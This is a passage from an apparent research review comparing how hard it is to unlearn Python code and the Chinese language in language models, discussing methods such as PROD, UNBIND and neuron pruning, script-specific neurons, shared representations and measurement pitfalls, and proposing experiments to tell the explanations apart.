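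The researchers blame code's strict syntax and the precise dependencies between its parts, which mean a small disturbance can ruin it. The methods also contributed, because they trained only on the material to be forgotten, with no retain set to protect the rest.

Their own method, PROD, gives the model a better target. At each position in a file to be forgotten, it sets the probability of the original next token to zero and scales up the others. It then keeps only the smallest set of tokens that covers 80% of the probability and scales those up again. The model trains on the result. Suppose a memorised file continues "for i in" with "range". With invented probabilities, the target would be:

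| Next token | Original model | Without "range" | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| items | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| data | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| list | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| All others | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 |

The remaining candidates come from the model's own predictions, so most of them are valid code. The model therefore learns to write something else at this point without learning to write bad code. Dropping the unlikely tokens matters because they would otherwise gain probability along with the good ones, and PROD worked worst without this step.

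PROD kept more of the model's coding ability than the other methods at the same level of forgetting. When the researchers prompted the model with longer or shorter openings of the forgotten files, the overlap between its output and the original code was about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while every other method exceeded 0.3. This test doesn't measure how quickly the model would relearn the files.

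Newer work reduces the side effects further. *UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the hidden states in one layer while the model runs. If a state resembles those from the programs to be forgotten, the method shifts it to make the next token of those programs less likely. Across two models and two collections of code, this reduced the reproduction of 300 Python programs by 97% to 99%. The models then solved at most two fewer problems on an extended version of HumanEval and at most six fewer on an extended version of MBPP. Because the weights are unchanged, anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention.

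If a model can stop reproducing 300 programs and still solve almost as many problems, its coding ability doesn't depend much on those programs. This helps copyright holders, but it also means that nobody can erase Python by unlearning Python programs one by one. Extending the forget set to all Python code would bring back the problem Shan and colleagues were trying to avoid, because the forgotten and retained programs would use the same patterns. Jiang and colleagues also found that models lost more coding ability when the pieces of code to be forgotten were longer.

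### Is Python a bundle of facts?

Some safety researchers argue that removing a skill can be similar to removing facts. To write Python, a model has to know its syntax, and to write a recursive function (one that calls itself), it has to know what such functions look like. Current models are unlikely to work these things out from scratch, so removing enough of this information should also remove the skill.

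The argument is easier to judge if one looks at the parts of Python separately.

| Part | Example | Where else the model needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Library names | `read_csv` in the pandas library | Almost nowhere |
| Layout rules | Indentation marks a block of code | A few other languages |
| Keywords | `if`, `for`, `return` | Most programming languages, and English |
| Patterns | Recursion, looping over a list | Nearly all programming languages |
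| Problem-solving | Turning a description into steps | All programming, and mathematics |

Erasure works best for names from software libraries. In one task, Jiang and colleagues tried to make models forget outdated functions from 252 software packages but still use the current ones. This harmed general coding less than forgetting whole files did, and it hardly required a special method. They scored each method by how often its results beat those of others on both forgetting and coding ability. On outdated functions, an existing method scored 0.52 and the special method, PROD, scored 0.58. On whole files, the same existing method scored only 0.01 and PROD scored 0.42.

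Syntax is harder to isolate because Python shares most of it with other languages. Of the 50 most common tokens in Pochinkov and Schoots's Python sample, most are punctuation, spaces, digits or ordinary English words such as "the", "of" and "License". Even "def" begins a function in both Python and Ruby. A model could lose that rule for Python and keep it for Ruby only if it stored the two separately, and the results for CodeLlama suggest that it often doesn't.

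The lower rows of the table aren't specific to Python. A model that lost every fact specific to Python but could still program in Java would still have the method for sorting a list and would lack only Python's notation. A user could probably supply much of that notation by pasting a short guide to Python into the prompt. Foreign vocabulary is much harder to supply this way, because a human language has tens of thousands of words, while Python has only about 35 keywords.

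Models may also store facts and skills differently. A model has to memorise a fact such as a person's birthday because no rule predicts it, but a skill may rely on a procedure that works for inputs the model has never seen. Deleting memorised examples would not necessarily damage that procedure.

A relearning test could show which parts of Python are really gone. The experimenter would train the erased model on half of the Python libraries, then test it on the other half. Function names in one library reveal little about those in another, so if the untrained half came back as well, the model must still have contained it. The same test would not work for syntax, because a model that relearned Python's loop syntax might infer its conditional syntax, and a model that retained Java could infer even more. Rapid recovery of syntax would therefore not prove that the erasure had failed. The fair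 comparison is an oracle trained on Java and other code but no Python, which would probably learn Python quickly too.

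## Why do code and Chinese respond differently to erasure?

No published experiment seems to have erased code and Chinese from the same model by the same method, so it is unknown which is easier to erase. Separate studies suggest that erasing code mainly risks harming mathematics and other programming languages, while erasing Chinese can harm Japanese and sometimes unrelated languages such as French. One likely reason for the difference is that Chinese has thousands of tokens that English never uses, whereas code consists largely of tokens that English also uses. This makes Chinese easier to suppress, though not necessarily easier to remove from the model.

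### The nearest things to a direct comparison

Li and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they applied Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection to both programming and Chinese. However, they checked whether the model kept other skills, such as mathematics, after erasing programming, and whether it kept six other languages after erasing Chinese, so the side effects are not comparable.

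Comparing results from different papers raises the same problem. Pochinkov and Schoots pruned code neurons and measured the damage on general text, little of which closely resembles code. Tang and colleagues switched off Chinese neurons and measured the damage on Japanese and other languages. If they had tested only English, erasing Chinese would probably have seemed to do much less damage to other languages.

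Roland and colleagues did remove Lisp and three technical subjects from one model by one method, but they had no module for Chinese.

Broad abilities seem harder to isolate than narrow ones. *SCALPEL* (2026) made small edits to the weights of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to remove abilities in 24 areas. In the area labelled "language generation", accuracy fell only from 100% to 77.8%, while the model's overall perplexity rose from 11.12 to 50.60. The researchers attribute this to circuitry that many abilities share. Writing programs and writing Chinese both involve generating long texts, so the result doesn't indicate which would be easier to erase.

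*Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models* (2024) found that the degree of forgetting depends largely on the task used for evaluation rather than the task the model was trained to forget. Code and Chinese might therefore give different results even under identical training.

### Tokens that English doesn't need

A developer can ban or delete the Chinese tokens in a model's vocabulary with almost no effect on English. Code has no comparable list of tokens. Take this line of Python, which ends with a comment for human readers:

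`for price in prices: total += price  # add each price`

The words are all ordinary English, and the colon and number sign also appear in English text. Only `+=` belongs mainly to code. Banning it would achieve little, because the model could write `total = total + price` instead.

This difference also affects fine-tuning. A model can reach a high loss on Chinese text by making every Chinese token unlikely, which doesn't harm its English. But code shares tokens such as "for" and "in" with English, so making them unlikely everywhere would harm the model's English and raise the loss on the retain set. To do badly only on code, the model has to use context to distinguish code from English.

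There is therefore a shortcut for Chinese that doesn't exist for code, but it only suppresses Chinese without removing it. A high loss after fine-tuning is weaker evidence of removal for Chinese than for code.

### Do language neurons respond to the script?

The separation might extend beyond the vocabulary. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tested whether the neurons that seem specific to a language respond to the language itself or to its script. The researchers used LAPE, the entropy method, to find language-specific neurons for sentences in languages such as Chinese, Hindi and Russian, both in their usual script and romanised (rewritten in Latin letters). They repeated the search on sentences with their words in random order.

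They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column below converts their approximate average overlaps into a number of shared neurons, assuming each list has 100.

| Texts compared | Overlap | Neurons shared |
|---|---|---|
| Original and romanised, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.11 | 20 |
| Original and romanised, Llama-3-8B | 0.25 | 40 |
| Normal and shuffled word order | 0.60 | 75 |

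Changing the script replaced most of the neurons, while shuffling the word order left most of them unchanged. For Chinese and Japanese, the overlap after shuffling often exceeded 0.7. Romanised text shared almost no neurons with English, so the models don't process romanised Chinese as a kind of English.

The researchers argue that ignorance of romanised text does not explain the low overlap, because larger models can translate it. Their translation scores support this for Russian but not for Chinese or Japanese. The next table shows how close in meaning the models' English translations were to reference translations, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

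| Language | Llama-3-8B, original script | Llama-3-8B, romanised | Gemma-2-9B, original script | Gemma-2-9B, romanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Romanised Chinese is hard to understand partly because many characters share one spelling. The neurons may differ for Chinese simply because the model barely understands the romanised version.

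The method may also exaggerate the effect. The researchers reran the search on the romanised texts, so LAPE compared romanised Chinese with romanised Russian and Hindi. LAPE's selection depends on which texts it compares, so some neurons would have dropped off the list for that reason alone. Removing accents from text that was already romanised also changed most of the selected neurons, although the script stayed the same. The neurons may therefore respond to particular tokens more than to a script.

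Some of these neurons do seem to help a model stay in one script. When the researchers switched off the neurons that had survived shuffling, Gemma-2-2B wrote "Stanford" as 斯坦ford, starting in Chinese characters and finishing in Latin letters. They report that the text remained fluent.

The study didn't include code, but in other work, pruning has separated code from general text fairly well. If neurons responded mainly to tokens, code should share many neurons with English and be harder to separate from it than Chinese is, so the surrounding context must matter too. The word "for" can presumably activate different neurons in a program and in English prose.

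### Damage to languages with other scripts

If Chinese were separate only because of its characters, erasing it should damage Japanese and spare languages in the Latin alphabet. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in perplexity. But when answers from the largest LLaMA-2 were graded, scores for French and Spanish fell about as much as those for Japanese. Blocking Chinese with Neuron Adjust also hurt at least one other language, in a test that didn't include Japanese.

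Experiments on forgetting facts also cast doubt on whether script is a firm boundary. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) includes tests in which the multilingual model Aya 23 had to forget facts in Chinese, apparently both in characters and in romanised form. The results are given as p-values, and a fact set with a p-value above 0.1 counts as forgotten.

| Facts unlearned in | Asked in characters | Asked in romanised Chinese |
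|---|---|---|
| Characters | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| Romanised Chinese | 0.116 | 0.184 |

Unlearning facts in romanised Chinese also made the model forget them in Chinese characters, and forgetting in the other direction nearly reached the threshold. Unlearning the facts in English did not cause enough forgetting in Chinese characters to reach it. The two written forms of Chinese therefore seem to share more than the neuron lists suggest. In another model, however, none of the four values reached the threshold, and the Hindi example from Skow and colleagues showed almost no forgetting across scripts.

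Xiang and colleagues examined how unlearning affected the facts a model was supposed to keep. Unlearning in one language sometimes damaged these facts in that language, but the changes in other languages were generally small and followed no consistent pattern by script or language family. Script alone is therefore a poor guide to where damage will appear, at least when the target is a set of facts.

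### A shared space for Chinese and code

Another possible explanation is that programming uses computations that other tasks need, while Chinese mostly needs its own processing for reading and producing text. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that languages share a representation in a model's middle layers, and that the model also uses it for other kinds of input, such as code.

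For Chinese, researchers ran 5,260 professionally translated sentence pairs through Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese. Translations had more similar hidden states than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The researchers also gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese passages and used the logit lens to read its next-word predictions at intermediate layers. Between layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself.

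Something similar happens with code. The researchers examined 6,923 commas inside Python lists such as `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]`. In the middle layers of Llama-2, the hidden state after a comma was closer to the English word "and" than to the next token in the program. Before a function argument, the hidden state was closer to the argument's general role, such as "start" or "end", than to what the programmer had written.

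Wu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this shared space by changing it and observing the output. Python's `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` produce the same numbers, but only the longer form includes the starting number. For 159 calls of the short form, they added the difference between the vectors for "start" and "end" to the hidden state in layer 17. This made Llama-2 switch to the long form in up to 67% of cases. In Chinese product reviews, adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the tone about as well as using the Chinese words did.

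These experiments show that Chinese and code both pass through a space shared with English, so that space alone can't explain why they would respond differently to erasure. The evidence is broader for Chinese, because Wu and colleagues could not find English and Python texts as closely matched as translations. As the nearest substitute, they used a formal notation for sentence meaning, in which "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" contains the expression `sell.agent(x1, Eleanor)`. Hidden states for a sentence were closer to those for its own notation than to those for a version with the two names swapped, except in BLOOM, where the difference was small.

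Code and Chinese may respond differently because of what the model computes in the shared space. A Chinese sentence about a village needs mostly the same computation as an English one, so a method could disable the conversion to and from Chinese and leave the rest intact. A program also requires the model to track variables and plan a sequence of steps, and mathematics needs some of the same operations. In Qwen2.5-14B, switching off one attention head damaged both programming and mathematics but hardly affected general tests.

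Unlearning also tends to spread to anything that uses the same computation. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* reports that making a model forget that Paris is the capital of France weakens "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as much as it weakens the fact about Paris. One way to make "Paris" less likely is to damage the model's idea of a capital, which it uses for both facts. Similarly, making Python's `return` less likely might damage the model's idea of a function, which it also uses for Java.

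Code and Chinese respond differently partly because they are different kinds of things. Chinese is a notation for saying almost anything, whereas "code" means both a family of notations and the skill of programming. Erasing Chinese is closer to erasing only Python's notation than to erasing the skill of programming, which would be more like erasing the ability to tell a story in any language.

### How much of each the model has read

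Code and Chinese could also respond differently because they make up different shares of the training data. A model trained heavily on one kind of text may reuse what it learned from that text for everything else, so erasing that knowledge causes more damage. English fits this pattern, since it dominated LLaMA-2's training data but had far fewer language-specific neurons than Chinese. Code fits too, since programming languages were harder to isolate in CodeLlama, which had extra training on code.

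Wu and colleagues found that the shared space depends on the training data. When the English-centred Llama models process Chinese, their middle-layer representations are closer to English words than to Chinese ones, while the reverse happens when Baichuan-2 processes English. BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, has no clearly dominant language in its middle layers. Erasing Chinese would therefore probably damage English more in Baichuan-2 than in Llama-2, which would mean that the difficulty of erasing Chinese depends on the model.

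The effect of a language's share of the training data is hard to separate from other causes because the kinds of text differ in so many ways. That share is also hard to define, because a model can learn much of what Lisp requires from other code, and perhaps some Japanese characters from Chinese text.

A cleaner test would be to train two small models on the same languages, one with 10% code and 1% Chinese, the other with 1% code and 10% Chinese. If training share were the main cause, code should be harder to isolate than Chinese in the first model and easier in the second.

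### The same rise in loss can mean different things

The apparent difference might also come from the measurement. Suppose a method raises a model's perplexity on code from 2.5 to 10 and on Chinese from 12 to 48. Perplexity has quadrupled in both cases, so the loss has risen by ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. These equal increases don't necessarily mean that the method erased both equally well.

One way to check is to measure how far each loss has moved towards that of an oracle trained without the erased data. An oracle trained without code would still have learned English words, numbers and brackets, so its loss on code might be only 3.5. Nearly every token of Chinese text would be new to an oracle trained without Chinese, so its loss there might be 8.0. Both values are invented to illustrate how much the reference point matters.

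| | Code | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity before and after | 2.5 → 10 | 12 → 48 |
| Loss before and after | 0.92 → 2.30 | 2.48 → 3.87 |
| Rise in loss | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Assumed loss of the oracle | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Share of the gap to the oracle closed | 54% | 25% |

Another check is the compute ratio, which Roland and colleagues read from a curve fitted to an ordinary model's loss during training. The ratio accounts for later reductions in loss taking more training than earlier ones.

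Suppose that the loss on both code and Chinese falls according to this curve, where *f* is the fraction of training completed:

loss = final loss × *f*<sup>−0.2</sup>

In the example above, the altered model would then match an ordinary model that had completed 1% of its training on code, and one that had completed 11% on Chinese. Real curves differ in shape between kinds of text, which could narrow or reverse this gap.

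Loss per token also depends on how much text a token covers. A token in a program may be a run of spaces or a closing bracket, which is easy to predict without understanding the program. Such tokens keep the average loss low even when the model no longer predicts the right function. Task scores have the opposite bias, because one wrong token can make a program fail, while a Chinese paragraph with one odd word is still readable.

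Perplexity can even improve when a language breaks down. In the script study, the researchers took the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B that were specific to Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with averages from English text. Hindi perplexity fell to 31% of its original value because the model's continuations often switched to English, which is easier for it to predict. In Llama-3-8B, the same change multiplied the perplexity by 7.7, which the researchers attribute to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

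The perplexities in that study are unusual. The reported ratios and differences imply that the unaltered Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of about 2,400 on English, whereas the much older OPT-1.3B had about 12 on general text. The study's perplexities therefore can't be compared with those from the pruning experiments on code.

### What each explanation predicts

Romanised Chinese, Japanese and code with non-Latin identifiers could help distinguish the explanations. Identifiers are the names programmers give to variables and functions. Python allows Chinese characters in them, so `总数 = 价格 * 3` is a valid line that multiplies a price by three. The table shows the results we would expect from each explanation if it were the main cause.

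| Main cause | Romanised Chinese after erasing Chinese | Japanese after erasing Chinese | Code with Chinese identifiers after erasing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | Mostly survives | Suffers most where it uses Chinese characters | The names survive better than the Latin parts |
| Shared computation | Suffers about as much as English | Suffers about as much as Korean | Fails as badly as ordinary code |
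| Training share | Is lost easily, because the model has seen little of it | Suffers more if the model has read much more Chinese than Japanese | Fails sooner than ordinary code, because it is rarer |
| The measure | Seems less damaged per token, because it needs more tokens per word | Damage looks different per token and per character | The same rise in loss means less lost ability, because the loss was higher to begin with |

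Existing evidence on Japanese is mixed. Tang and colleagues' perplexity results fit the explanation based on tokens, but their graded answers better fit the explanation based on shared computation. The two tests used LLaMA-2 models of different sizes, so model size may also contribute to the disagreement.

Romanised Chinese is a poor test in current models because they perform poorly on it even before erasure. Russian would work better. Gemma-2-9B translates romanised Russian almost as well as Cyrillic Russian, so a developer could erase Russian using only Cyrillic text and then test the model on romanised Russian. If the model still translated it well, the erasure would have removed the Cyrillic form but left much of the language.

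No one seems to have tested code with Chinese identifiers, but a short program could produce it by renaming the variables in existing Python files without changing what the files do. Researchers could also test a model on these files after erasing Chinese. A model that had lost only its Chinese should have trouble with the names but still handle the loops and arithmetic correctly.

A direct comparison would need a small model trained on English, Japanese, Chinese, mathematics and code, with equal amounts of Chinese and code. Researchers could erase Chinese from one copy and code from another by the same method, and train an oracle for each. They would then compare the damage to Japanese and mathematics, and measure how quickly each copy relearned what it had lost. The experiments on Korean and Spanish used models of 100 million parameters or fewer, so a university laboratory should be able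 to afford this comparison.
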